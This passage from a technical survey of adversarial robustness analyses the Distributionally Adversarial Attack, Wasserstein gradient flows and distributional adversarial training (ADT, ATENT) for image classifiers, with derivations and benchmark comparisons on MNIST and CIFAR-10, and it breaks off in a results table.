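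Penalised Wasserstein training did no better than ordinary training on MNIST, where the difference is within one standard deviation, and only somewhat better on CIFAR-10. Xu and Zhu attribute this to the missing concavity. That is plausible, but the one-dimensional example suggests another reason. On CIFAR-10 they gave the methods the same penalty, equivalent to γ = 5, but an equal γ doesn't mean an equal budget. Over the 20 steps they use, the noise in their Langevin update is enough by itself to spread each input value by about 0.16, and the Wasserstein method has no such noise. The Wasserstein method may therefore have trained against a much weaker adversary. The clean errors are consistent with this, since the Sinkhorn methods lost 5 to 8 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the Wasserstein method lost none. A fairer test would tune each method to the same average movement, as Wang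 did, and would include a network trained with PGD, which neither Wang nor Xu and Zhu included.

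## The Distributionally Adversarial Attack: an energy over interacting samples

Sinkhorn training spreads each image over a cloud of altered copies, but the clouds of different images never affect each other. In an earlier attack, DAA, the images do interact. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) introduced it in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*. DAA moves a batch of test images together, and the direction in which each image moves depends partly on where the others are. They used it only to attack already trained networks, not for training.

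### An energy for the attacked data

Zheng and colleagues give every distribution $Q$ of attacked images, with density $q$, the energy

$$\mathcal{E}(Q)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,y;\theta)]+c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p),\qquad p(x)\propto e^{-\ell(x,y;\theta)},$$

and the attack tries to raise it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is $\mathbb{E}_Q[\log q-\log p]$. It is zero when $q=p$ and grows as the two distributions separate. The weight $c\ge0$ is a setting. The reason for the KL term is that earlier work had found adversarial examples mostly where natural images are rare, so a good adversarial distribution should lie far from the natural one.

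The density $p$ is a poor model of natural images, though. With cross-entropy loss, $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. So $p$ is high for any image that the network labels correctly with confidence, whether or not the image looks like a digit.

Substituting $p$ into the energy shows what the KL term adds:

$$\mathcal{E}(Q)=(1+c)\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]+c\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log q]+\text{constant}.$$

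Part of it repeats the expected loss. The rest, $\mathbb{E}_Q[\log q]$, is the negative entropy of $Q$, which is larger when $Q$ is more concentrated. For example, if $Q$ is uniform over a region, halving the region's volume raises this term by $\ln 2\approx0.69$. To raise this energy, an attacker should therefore look for high-loss images and also bunch them together.

Zheng and colleagues add that the energy is convex in $Q$, which they say makes the problem easier to solve. Convexity helps with minimisation, but the attack maximises, and a convex function can have many local maxima.

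### Steepest ascent for a whole distribution

A gradient flow is steepest ascent with infinitely small steps. We can picture $Q$ as a cloud of particles, each of which is an image. Each particle moves uphill on the first variation $\delta\mathcal{E}/\delta Q$, a function whose value at $x$ is the rate at which the energy rises as mass is added at $x$. As the particles move, $Q$ changes, and so does this function. The flow is named after Wasserstein because it raises the energy fastest per unit of $W_2$ distance travelled.

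In symbols, the velocity of a grain at $x$ and the resulting change in the cloud are

$$v_t(x)=\nabla_x\frac{\delta\mathcal{E}}{\delta Q_t}(x),\qquad \partial_t Q_t=-\nabla\cdot(Q_t v_t).$$

The second equation expresses that mass only moves and never appears or vanishes. If the energy is the expected loss alone, the first variation is $\ell$ itself, and each image climbs its own loss without regard to the rest. For the energy of Zheng and colleagues the velocity is

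$$v_t=(1+c)\nabla\ell+c\,\nabla\log q_t .$$

The last term points to where the cloud is densest. Putting it into the equation for the cloud gives $-c\,\Delta q_t$, which is heat diffusion run backwards. This sharpens bumps instead of smoothing them out, so tiny changes in the starting distribution can lead to very different results. In addition, a finite set of samples has no density and its KL divergence from $p$ is infinite, so a practical method has to smooth the samples somehow.

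In the theory, the flow starts at $p$ and runs until it reaches the edge of a $W_2$ ball. Zheng and colleagues state that this maximises the energy within the ball. This claim seems too strong, because steepest ascent to the edge of a region may not end at the region's highest point.

### Two updates for a batch of images

Both versions of DAA start from the test images, usually with a little random noise added, and treat a batch of $M$ images as particles. Both versions keep PGD's sign step and clipping but change the gradient.

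DAA-BLOB smears each particle into a blob with the kernel $K(x,x')=\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/h)$, which is 1 when two images coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. Its update, with step size $\tau$, is

$$x_i\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_i+\tau\,\mathrm{sign}\Big\{\nabla\ell(x_i)+\frac cM\sum_{j=1}^M\big[K(x_i,x_j)\nabla\ell(x_j)+\nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big\}\Big).$$

Each image moves along the sum of its own loss gradient, the other images' loss gradients weighted by how close they are to it, and a term that depends only on the images' positions.

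DAA-DGF (for "discrete gradient flow") starts from a different approximation. Each step looks for the distribution with the highest energy after a charge proportional to its squared $W_2$ distance from the previous one. Zheng and colleagues simplify the result to

$$x_i\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_i+\tau\,\mathrm{sign}\Big\{\nabla\ell(x_i)-w\sum_{j=1}^M\Big(\frac{d_{ij}}\lambda-1\Big)e^{-d_{ij}/\lambda}(x_i-x_j)\Big\}\Big),$$

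where $d_{ij}=\|x_i-x_j\|^2$, $\lambda$ sets the range of the interaction, and $w$ is a single tuned weight that absorbs $c$. This version ignores the other images' loss gradients and uses only their positions.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so moving the whole test set at once would cost too much. The minibatch scheme is:

1. Shuffle the test images and divide them into batches of 100 to 200.
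2. Update every batch for a fixed number of steps.
3. Shuffle again, so that each image gets new companions, and repeat for several rounds.

DAA reduces to PGD in two cases. If $c=0$, the interaction disappears. If $M=1$, the image interacts only with itself, so the position terms are zero and DAA-BLOB reduces to $(1+c)\nabla\ell$. This has the same sign as $\nabla\ell$, so DAA has no advantage over PGD for an attacker with only one image to alter.

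The interaction is still weak with larger batches. Zheng and colleagues set $h$ to the squared median distance between particles divided by $\log M$, so a particle at the median distance has a kernel value of exactly $1/M$. With $M=200$ and $c=1.1$, the settings for their best MNIST result, that particle's gradient enters the update with a weight of $1.1/200^2$, or about 0.00003. But the sign function discards magnitude, so even a tiny interaction determines which way a pixel moves when the pixel's own gradient is almost zero, which is common when the network is confident.

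The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ limits the change to every pixel of every image to the same $\varepsilon$, so no image can pass unused budget to another. DAA therefore allows only the perturbations that a pointwise attack allows, despite its name and the $W_2$ ball in its theory. Interaction between images cannot improve on solving each image's own problem exactly. It can only help when PGD would otherwise stop at a poor local maximum.

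### The sign of the interaction

Raising the energy should bunch the images together, but DAA-BLOB as printed pushes them apart. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, checks this.

The KL term contributes the velocity $\nabla\log q-\nabla\log p$. Smoothing this with the kernel gives, for a particle at $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim Q}\big[K(x,\tilde x)\,\nabla_{\tilde x}(\log q(\tilde x)-\log p(\tilde x))\big].$$

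Since $q\nabla\log q=\nabla q$, integrating by parts turns the part with $\log q$ into $-\mathbb{E}_Q[\nabla_{\tilde x}K]$, provided that the boundary terms vanish. And $\nabla\log p=-\nabla\ell$. The direction that raises the KL divergence is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim Q}\big[K(x,\tilde x)\nabla\ell(\tilde x)-\nabla_{\tilde x}K(x,\tilde x)\big].$$

Equation 14 of the paper gives this gradient as $\mathbb{E}_Q[K\nabla\log p+\nabla K]$, which has the wrong sign. The particle update in Equation 17 has the same error. Equation 21, the final DAA-BLOB step, replaces $\nabla\log p$ with $+\nabla\ell$, which corrects one of the two terms.

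| Direction | Companions' loss gradients | Kernel gradient | Effect on nearby images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the KL term | $+K\nabla\ell$ | $-\nabla K$ | Attraction |
| Equations 14 and 17 | $-K\nabla\ell$ | $+\nabla K$ | Repulsion |
| Equation 21 | $+K\nabla\ell$ | $+\nabla K$ | Repulsion |

We can confirm the last column with two particles on a line. With $x_i$ at 0, $x_j$ at 1 and $h=1$, the gradient is $\nabla_{x_j}K=\tfrac2h(x_i-x_j)K\approx-0.74$. Adding it to $x_i$ moves $x_i$ left, away from $x_j$, and subtracting it moves $x_i$ towards $x_j$.

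The printed DAA-DGF update has a similar reversal. It repels two images when their squared distance is below $\lambda$ and attracts them, more weakly, when it is above, but raising the KL term requires attraction at close range.

The printed DAA-BLOB update is still a sensible attack, but it increases a different energy, $(1+c)\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$ plus $c$ times the entropy. This rewards high loss and variety, and the interaction draws the particles towards the Gibbs distribution with density proportional to $e^{+\ell}$. If the released code follows equation 21, the reported results are evidence for a repulsive search and provide no evidence about the energy that Zheng and colleagues set out to raise. It isn't obvious whether repulsion or attraction should work better. Repulsion exaggerates what distinguishes a digit from similar digits, while attraction blends it with its neighbours, some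 of which belong to other classes. Running both with everything else equal would show which works better.

### The results of 2018

Zheng and colleagues tested DAA mainly on networks trained against PGD attacks. Two came from MadryLab, Aleksander Madry's group at MIT, which had published them as a challenge to attackers. Zheng's group trained a third on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives the networks' accuracy under attacks that use the cross-entropy loss.

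| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3, 50 starts | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.2, 10 starts | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.49% | 68.54% | 45.09% |
| PGD with momentum | 89.29% | 69.72% | 45.86% |
| DAA-DGF | 88.92% | 66.04% | 45.07% |
| DAA-BLOB | 88.79% | 65.70% | 44.98% |

With random restarts on MNIST, DAA-BLOB fooled the network on 70 more of the 10,000 test images than PGD did. In single runs the gap was wider, with accuracy at about 90.5% under DAA-BLOB and 92.5% under PGD, so restarts provided much of the same benefit as the interaction between samples. Restarts also narrowed the gap on Fashion-MNIST, from 3.9 points to 2.8.

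On CIFAR-10 the gain over PGD was only 11 images. With a different loss, based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one, PGD did better by 3 images. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that CIFAR-10 images are too complex and sparse for the test set to represent the data distribution well, so the other images don't help in attacking each one. Later work suggests that PGD's search may instead have been easier on this network to begin with.

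They also report that DAA cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 16.43%, compared with about 70% under an earlier attack. But DAA took 50 steps and the earlier attack takes only one, so the comparison is not evidence that the interaction between samples strengthens the attack.

### How later attacks overtook it

The leaderboard in Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST challenge*, ranks attacks on the secret MNIST network, whose weights the group released in October 2017. These are some of the entries:

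| Attack | Accuracy left | Submitted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% | November 2017 |
| Score-difference attack, best target class | 88.85% | May 2018 |
| DAA | 88.79% | August 2018 |
| Interval attack | 88.59% | January 2019 |
| DAA, several settings merged | 88.56% | January 2019 |
| Interval attack, improved | 88.42% | February 2019 |
| MultiTargeted | 88.36% | August 2019 |
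| PGD with diversified starting points | 88.13% | February 2020 |
| Adaptive DAA | 88.06% | probably February 2020 |
| PCROS attack | 88.04% | October 2020 |
| Guided Local Attack | 88.00% | August 2021 |

DAA took first place from an attack that treats each image separately, beating it by 6 images. Five months later it lost the lead to the interval attack of *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019), which combines gradient steps with bounds on the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. A variant of DAA later regained first place. The leaderboard dates the variant to 29 February 2019, but 2019 was not a leap year. The year was probably 2020, because in October 2019 *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) still listed the interval attack's 88.42% as the best earlier result. Madry and colleagues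 stopped accepting submissions to the leaderboard in May 2022.

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, DAA with 10 restarts had reduced accuracy to 44.71%, compared with 45.21% for the standard PGD entry. FAB, introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), took the lead next by reducing accuracy to 44.51%. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error by approximating the boundary between two classes with a plane, projecting the image onto it, and repeatedly pulling the result back towards the original. MultiTargeted, by Gowal and colleagues, then reduced accuracy to 44.03%. It runs PGD with a new target on each restart, trying to raise the score of one particular wrong class above that of the correct class.

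The strongest evidence against DAA's advantage comes from plain PGD. Gowal and colleagues tuned the optimiser, step size and loss, and reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 89.03% with 100 steps and 50 restarts. Zheng and colleagues' PGD had reduced it to 89.49% with twice as many steps, so about two thirds of DAA's 70-image lead disappears against a better-tuned baseline. With 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21%, well below DAA's original result, but used 180 times as many gradient steps per image. A long PGD run also beat DAA on CIFAR-10, reducing accuracy to 44.51%.

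Gowal and colleagues found that for the MNIST network the number of restarts mattered much more than the choice of loss. They attributed this to the network's strongly nonlinear behaviour around the data, which creates many local maxima. The robust CIFAR-10 networks they studied were close to linear near each image. This difference fits DAA's record, because a new search method helps most where PGD often gets stuck.

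Croce and Hein independently compared DAA and PGD on 1,000 images per dataset. On MadryLab's public MNIST network at $\varepsilon=0.3$, a single run of DAA reduced accuracy to 89.5%, and a single run of PGD reduced it to 91.3%. PGD with 10 restarts reduced it to 88.3%. DAA with 50 restarts reached 87.2% and PGD with 100 restarts reached 87.6%, a difference of 4 images. DAA was also slower, taking 11,736 seconds for five values of $\varepsilon$ on MNIST, compared with 3,825 seconds for PGD.

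DAA did far worse than PGD on their own robust CIFAR-10 network, leaving 56.3% accuracy at $\varepsilon=8/255$ where PGD left 29.6%. This is hard to reconcile with the near tie that Zheng and colleagues found on MadryLab's network. The most likely cause is an interaction weight that didn't suit the new network, since they chose a separate weight for each dataset because the pixel ranges and architectures differed. If so, DAA needs retuning for every target, which is a serious drawback in a test of robustness.

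None of these comparisons shows that the attack benefits from information in other images. The interaction also changes the search path, and random noise of the same size might work equally well. The leaderboard gives this some support, since PGD with more varied starting points reached 88.13% without any interaction. A direct test would keep the steps and restarts fixed and replace the images that each image interacts with, using either noise or unrelated images.

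### Signed steps as a flow

DAA's theory describes a smooth flow, but its algorithm takes signed steps and clips them, and Zheng and colleagues don't connect the two. Weigand and colleagues connect them for the case where samples don't interact.

In an ordinary gradient flow an image moves faster where the energy is steeper. A signed step does not work like this, because every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. Weigand and colleagues obtain a flow with constant speed by taking a limit. For an energy $E$ that the attack lowers, here minus the loss, they start from the family

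$$|u'|^{p-2}u'=-\nabla E(u),$$

where $u(t)$ is the image at time $t$. Taking lengths on both sides gives $|u'|=|\nabla E|^{1/(p-1)}$. At $p=2$ this is the ordinary flow. As $p$ grows, the speed tends to 1 wherever the gradient isn't zero. The limiting curves, which they call ∞-curves of maximal slope, satisfy two conditions: the speed is at most 1, and the energy falls at least as fast as its slope.

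Measuring speed in the $\ell_\infty$ norm lets every pixel move at speed 1 at once. The energy then falls fastest when each pixel moves against the sign of its derivative, which is the signed-gradient rule. If a derivative is zero, that pixel may move at any velocity between $-1$ and $1$. After time $t$ no pixel has moved further than $t$, so the flow cannot leave the budget early.

PGD fits this picture exactly. Each step replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the current image and finds the best point within $\tau$ of that image and within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm both limits are boxes, and the best point in their overlap is the signed step followed by clipping. As $\tau$ shrinks, these steps converge, at least along a subsequence, to an ∞-curve of maximal slope. The convergence proof requires a continuously differentiable loss, which rules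 out ReLU networks, but it covers the clipping because the $\varepsilon$ budget enters as a convex term.

The restriction to a subsequence is there because the flow may not be unique. For example, a single pixel $x$ with loss $x^2/2$ has zero gradient at its starting point of 0, so staying at 0 satisfies both conditions, but so does moving left or right at speed 1. Signed steps from exactly 0 never move the pixel, while a small random start sends it one way or the other. The theorem also describes only the path of the attack and does not guarantee that the path ends at the highest loss within the budget.

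Weigand and colleagues study energies of distributions that are averages of a function of one image. They show that a flow of the distribution is then a collection of individual paths, nearly all of which follow the signed flow independently. This result does not cover the interaction between samples in DAA, because DAA's entropy term is not such an average.

### Data and parameters that move together

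In García Trillos and García Trillos (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics*, the parameters become particles too, which turns the attack into a method of training. Their main example is a network with one hidden layer,

$$h_\nu(x)=\int a\,f(b\cdot x)\,d\nu(a,b),$$

where $f$ is the activation function. Each neuron is a particle $(a,b)$, and the distribution $\nu$ of neurons is the network. The adversary chooses a transport plan $\pi$ from the original data to altered data, and the two sides play the game

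$$\min_\nu\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,\tilde z)\sim\pi}\big[\ell(h_\nu(\tilde x),\tilde y)-\gamma\|z-\tilde z\|^2\big].$$

This is the penalised objective of Sinha and colleagues, except that here the adversary may change labels at a finite cost. The adversary's plan may also split a data point among several altered copies.

The algorithm gives every data point $z_i$ a set of copies $\tilde z_{ij}$ with weights $\omega_{ij}$. Write $U_{ij}$ for the loss minus the penalty at a copy. In continuous time, the copies follow

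$$\frac{d\tilde z_{ij}}{dt}=\eta_t\nabla U_{ij},\qquad \frac{d\omega_{ij}}{dt}=\kappa\,\omega_{ij}\big(U_{ij}-\bar U_i\big),$$

where $\eta_t$ is a learning rate, $\kappa$ sets the speed of reweighting, and $\bar U_i$ is the weighted average over the copies of $z_i$. Copies that do better than average gain weight from the other copies of the same point, so the total weight of each data point stays fixed. The neurons follow the same two rules with the signs reversed. Unlike DAA's particles, copies of different data points have no kernel between them. They affect each other only through the network that they all attack.

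García Trillos and García Trillos prove three results, all of which assume that the data and parameters stay in bounded regions and that the payoff, its first variations and their gradients are bounded and Lipschitz (they change at a limited rate). Sigmoid and squared-ReLU activations with a squared loss satisfy these conditions, but the plain ReLU does not.

The first theorem shows that, over any fixed time interval and with suitable starting samples, the particle system approaches a limiting flow of two distributions as the number of particles grows. One has to sample the data points first and then many copies for each, because randomly sampling pairs of original and altered points is not enough in general.

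The next theorem describes the limiting flow's long-run behaviour. It assumes that the payoff is convex in $\nu$ and concave in $\pi$, which holds in the example whenever the loss is convex in the prediction. It also assumes that the initial densities of the neurons over the parameter region, and of each data point's copies over the data region, are everywhere above some positive constant. Then the time averages of $\nu$ and $\pi$ eventually form an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain more than a chosen tolerance $\delta$ by changing its strategy alone. The averaged network's worst-case penalised loss is then within $\delta$ of the lowest possible.

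This is a global guarantee for a problem that is not convex in the positions of the neurons, but the learning rate must satisfy a strict condition. If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, $B$ the bound on the gradients and $\bar\eta$ the total of $\eta_t$ over all time, the theorem requires $4(L+B)^2\bar\eta<\delta$. No particle can travel further than $B\bar\eta$, and moving every particle that far changes the payoff by less than $\delta/16$. So the particles hardly move, and the guarantee comes from reweighting a cloud of particles that already covers the space. Such coverage is infeasible for images, since even a grid with only two values for each of MNIST's 784 pixels has about $10^{236}$ points. García Trillos and García Trillos acknowledge that the assumption is strong, and note that other theories of neural-network training make similar ones.

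Their last theorem removes this starting condition for the adversary. If γ is large enough and the loss and activation are twice differentiable, the squared slope of the adversary's payoff is always at least a fixed multiple of how far the payoff is below its maximum, so there are no local maxima below the global one. This is the counterpart of Sinha and colleagues' concavity condition. The copies can then start anywhere, including at the original data, and climb at full speed while the parameters change much more slowly. The neurons still have to start spread over the whole parameter region.

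## Learning a distribution of perturbations around each input

In the game that García Trillos and García Trillos analyse, the adversary may split one data point among several altered copies. Two methods from 2020 train deep networks against such an adversary. Both give each image its own probability distribution over perturbations and train the network to lower the average loss over that distribution, instead of the loss at the single worst perturbation.

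Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) call their version ADT, after the paper's title, *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. They worry that a network trained against one attack may learn to resist little else. Feature scattering, an earlier defence, kept 68.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, but only 37.5% under an attack that steers the network's internal features towards those of an image from another class. A varied set of perturbations should be harder to overfit. *NATTACK* (2019) had already searched for a distribution of adversarial examples around an image, but did so to attack existing networks.

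### Why the adversary needs an entropy term

For each image $x_i$, the ADT adversary chooses a density $p_i$ over perturbations $\delta$ that change no pixel by more than ε. Training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{p_i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[\ell(x_i+\delta,y_i;\theta)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big\},\qquad H(p)=-\mathbb{E}_p[\log p].$$

The entropy $H$ is larger when $p$ spreads its probability more evenly, and $\lambda\ge0$ sets how much the adversary gains from spreading.

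With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary adversarial training. An average can't exceed the largest of the values it averages, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\big]\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta),$$

and the adversary reaches the right-hand side by putting all its probability on a worst perturbation. A single point has entropy minus infinity, so any positive λ rules this out.

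The inequality also means that, against a fixed network, the ADT adversary is never stronger than a perfect pointwise adversary. The Wasserstein adversary with finite $p$ is always at least as strong as a perfect pointwise one. They differ because ADT keeps every sample within ε of its own image, so unused budget from one image can't be used on another. In the earlier example of four images with ε = 2.5, the ADT adversary can't flip the image at distance 3 from its nearest misclassified point, however it spreads its perturbations, but the $W_2$ adversary can. Dong and colleagues make the same distinction between their method and DRO. If ADT improves robustness, it must be because varied perturbations make better training data or because the search works better.

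### The Gibbs distribution and the soft maximum

Dong and colleagues restrict the adversary to families of distributions that they can train. Without that restriction, the best distribution has a simple formula. For one image, let

$$q(\delta)=\frac{e^{\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\int_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}e^{\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)/\lambda}\,d\delta .$$

Then $\ell=\lambda\log q+\lambda\log Z$, and substituting this into the adversary's objective gives

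$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]+\lambda H(p)=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Only the last term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p=q$ and negative otherwise. So the best choice is $q$, a Gibbs distribution with temperature λ. The adversary's best score is $\lambda\log Z$, which equals

$$\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\text{uniform}}\Big[e^{\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)/\lambda}\Big]$$

plus a constant that depends only on the volume of the ball. This log-average-exponential loss is a soft maximum. It tends to the worst loss in the ball as λ goes to zero, and to the average loss under uniform noise as λ grows. Sinkhorn DRO minimises a similar quantity, with Gaussian noise in place of uniform noise and γκ in place of λ. *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* (2022) also samples perturbations from a density over the ball that is proportional to the exponential of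 a score.

Suppose an adversary has only three possible perturbations, with losses 1, 2 and 3. At λ = 1, their weights are in the ratio $e:e^2:e^3$.

| λ | Weight on loss 1 | Weight on loss 2 | Weight on loss 3 | Soft maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 2.89 |

At λ = 1, the Gibbs weights give a higher score than the obvious alternatives. Always choosing the third perturbation gives an expected loss of 3 and no entropy, for a score of 3. An even split gives a score of $2+\ln3\approx3.10$. The Gibbs weights give an expected loss of 2.58 and an entropy of 0.83, for a score of 3.41.

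The gradient of the soft maximum with respect to θ is the Gibbs-weighted average of the individual loss gradients. At λ = 1, a third of the training signal therefore comes from perturbations that PGD training would not use if it found the worst one.

### Three ways to represent the distribution

Sampling from $q$ directly is hard for an image with thousands of pixel values, so Dong and colleagues approximate it in three ways.

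**An explicit Gaussian.** The perturbation is a squashed Gaussian,

$$\delta=\varepsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r),\qquad r\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

with a separate mean and standard deviation for every pixel value. The tanh keeps $\delta$ inside the ball. Because $r$ doesn't depend on μ or σ, the trainer can draw it first, hold it fixed and differentiate through the formula. For pixel value $j$,

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\mu_j}=\varepsilon\big(1-\tanh^2(\mu_j+\sigma_jr_j)\big)\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial x_j},$$

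and the derivative with respect to $\sigma_j$ is $r_j$ times this. The entropy also has a closed form for each sample. It rewards large σ and penalises pushing a pixel hard against the edge of the ball.

For each image, training takes seven ascent steps on μ and σ, averaging the gradient over five samples at each step. An epoch takes nearly five times as long as in PGD training. The optimiser is Adam with both momentum settings at zero, so it takes signed steps of size 0.3. The inner loop is therefore close to PGD in stretched coordinates, with the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image.

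The identity above implies that the adversary looks for the squashed Gaussian closest to $q$ in KL divergence. The fit can be good if the loss is nearly linear in the ball, because the pixels are then almost independent under $q$. If $q$ has two separate peaks, a Gaussian with independent pixels will usually cover only one.

An **amortised generator** is a single neural network that produces μ and σ for every image, so the trainer doesn't have to optimise them from scratch each time. It takes as input the image and the loss gradients at the clean image and at its FGSM example. The generator and the classifier take their gradient steps simultaneously, using one sample per image. Training is nearly twice as fast as PGD training, but the generator may not have the capacity to find a good distribution for every image.

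**An implicit generator** is a network that takes the image and 64 random numbers $z$ and outputs a perturbation. It can represent distributions with more complicated shapes using a similar amount of computation, but it provides no density from which to compute the entropy. Dong and colleagues therefore train another network to predict $z$ from the perturbation, and reward the generator when the prediction is accurate. This discourages collapse, because $z$ can't be recovered if many values of it produce the same perturbation. The reward is a lower bound on the entropy, up to a constant, if we treat each output as the centre of a very narrow Gaussian. Without the Gaussian, the entropy would be minus infinity, because perturbations generated from 64 numbers can't fill a space of 3,072 dimensions.

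Dong and colleagues prove that you can solve the adversary's problem first and then update θ with the resulting distribution held fixed, as in PGD training. The proof requires the densities to be bounded and equicontinuous (none may vary too sharply). The explicit family meets these conditions if μ and σ stay within fixed limits, but the researchers could not verify the conditions for the implicit family.

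They set λ to 0.01, which is hard to interpret because entropy adds up over pixel values. For example, a loss might be linear in the ball and able to rise by at most 1, with all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image contributing equally. Under the paper's definition of entropy, the Gibbs adversary would gain only about 1% of that rise on average, hardly better than random noise. If the code averages the entropy over pixel values instead of summing it, the adversary would gain 99%. The results fit the averaged version better, because the learned distributions fooled a PGD-trained network about as often as PGD did.

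### ADT on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used a wide residual network (WRN-28-10) and $\ell_\infty$ attacks with ε = 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all six attacks, which include PGD and the feature attack.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 49.40% | 48.26% |
| ADT, explicit | 86.89% | 51.69% | 50.56% |
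| ADT, amortised | 87.82% | 51.26% | 50.04% |
| ADT, implicit | 88.00% | 51.23% | 49.81% |

ADT gained about two points of robust accuracy with no meaningful loss of clean accuracy. The more flexible implicit family did no better than the amortised Gaussian.

Other results suggest that the spread of the distribution matters. With λ = 0, the amortised version was about as robust as PGD training, and larger values improved robustness up to a point. An earlier method, L2L, trains a generator that returns one perturbation per image. With the same generator architecture and settings, L2L training gave 47.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD, four points less than training with either ADT generator. However, Dong and colleagues had to reimplement L2L and could not reproduce its published results.

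The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. At its strongest setting, it left the PGD-trained network with 54.4% accuracy and the ADT networks with 55.7% to 56.3%. Accuracy was higher than under gradient attacks, so there is no sign that ADT merely hides useful gradients from the attacker.

The gain over PGD training depends heavily on how well one tunes the baseline. Leslie Rice and colleagues had improved PGD training by stopping it early and choosing a better weight decay, a setting that shrinks the network's parameters during training. When Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with those settings and a larger network, PGD training kept 54.20% accuracy under the 100-step attack, while the explicit, amortised and implicit versions kept 55.01%, 54.58% and 54.43%. The explicit version's lead fell from 2.3 points to 0.8, and the implicit version's lead of 0.2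 is within the variation expected between training runs. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found that slight differences in weight decay, starting noise and the handling of batch normalisation could together shift robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five points, more than twice what ADT gained over PGD training under all six attacks combined.

Combining ADT with TRADES improved results more consistently. At β = 6, TRADES had 52.64% accuracy under all the attacks, and the three ADT versions had between 53.66% and 54.21%.

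### ATENT: gradient ascent with noise

Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, start from Entropy-SGD, a method that smooths the loss over small changes to a network's parameters. They apply the same idea to the data. Their method, ATENT, averages the loss over altered images $x'$ with density

$$p(x'\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(\ell(x',y;\theta)-\frac\gamma2\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big),$$

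cut off above some maximum loss so that the density has a finite total. This is a Gibbs distribution with temperature 1 and a penalty on distance in place of the ball. To draw from it, ATENT uses Langevin steps, here beside the matching PGD step for an $\ell_2$ ball:

$$\text{ATENT:}\quad x'\leftarrow x'+\tau\big(\nabla_{x'}\ell(x')+\gamma(x-x')\big)+\sqrt{2\tau}\,s\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

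$$\text{PGD:}\quad x'\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x'+\tau\nabla_{x'}\ell(x')\big).$$

The last term of the ATENT step is noise of scale $s$. Without it, the step is the inner loop of Sinha and colleagues' method. Like that method, the $\ell_2$ version of ATENT penalizes distance instead of setting a hard limit. Jagatap and colleagues choose γ so that the perturbations are close in size to the ε of the methods they compare against.

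For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they first tried penalizing the largest pixel change, but the penalty's gradient acts on only one pixel at a time, and training failed to converge. They replaced the penalty with clipping to the ball, as in PGD, but clipped only at the last Langevin step because this gave better results than clipping at every step. This version is meant to keep the ordinary pointwise budget, and again no image can use any of another image's budget.

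Langevin dynamics samples from the stated density when $s=1$ and the steps are small and numerous. Jagatap and colleagues use $s=0.001$ in most experiments, which lowers the temperature from 1 to one millionth. Using $s=1$ would hardly have been workable, because with γ = 0.05, a value they use against $\ell_2$ attacks, the penalty alone would let each pixel vary with a standard deviation of about 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

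In ATENT's main CIFAR-10 run, with ten steps of size 0.007, the added noise spreads each pixel value by only about 0.0004, roughly 1% of the ball's radius. Most of the variety in the perturbations must come from the random starting point, which PGD training usually has too. The training loss is a running average over the Langevin path, but the newest sample has a weight of 0.9, so ATENT trains mostly on one high-loss point per image, much as PGD training does.

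The following results are for the larger WRN-34-10 network on CIFAR-10, again with $\ell_\infty$ attacks at ε = 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. The Carlini–Wagner attack optimizes the gap between class scores.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | 49.27% |
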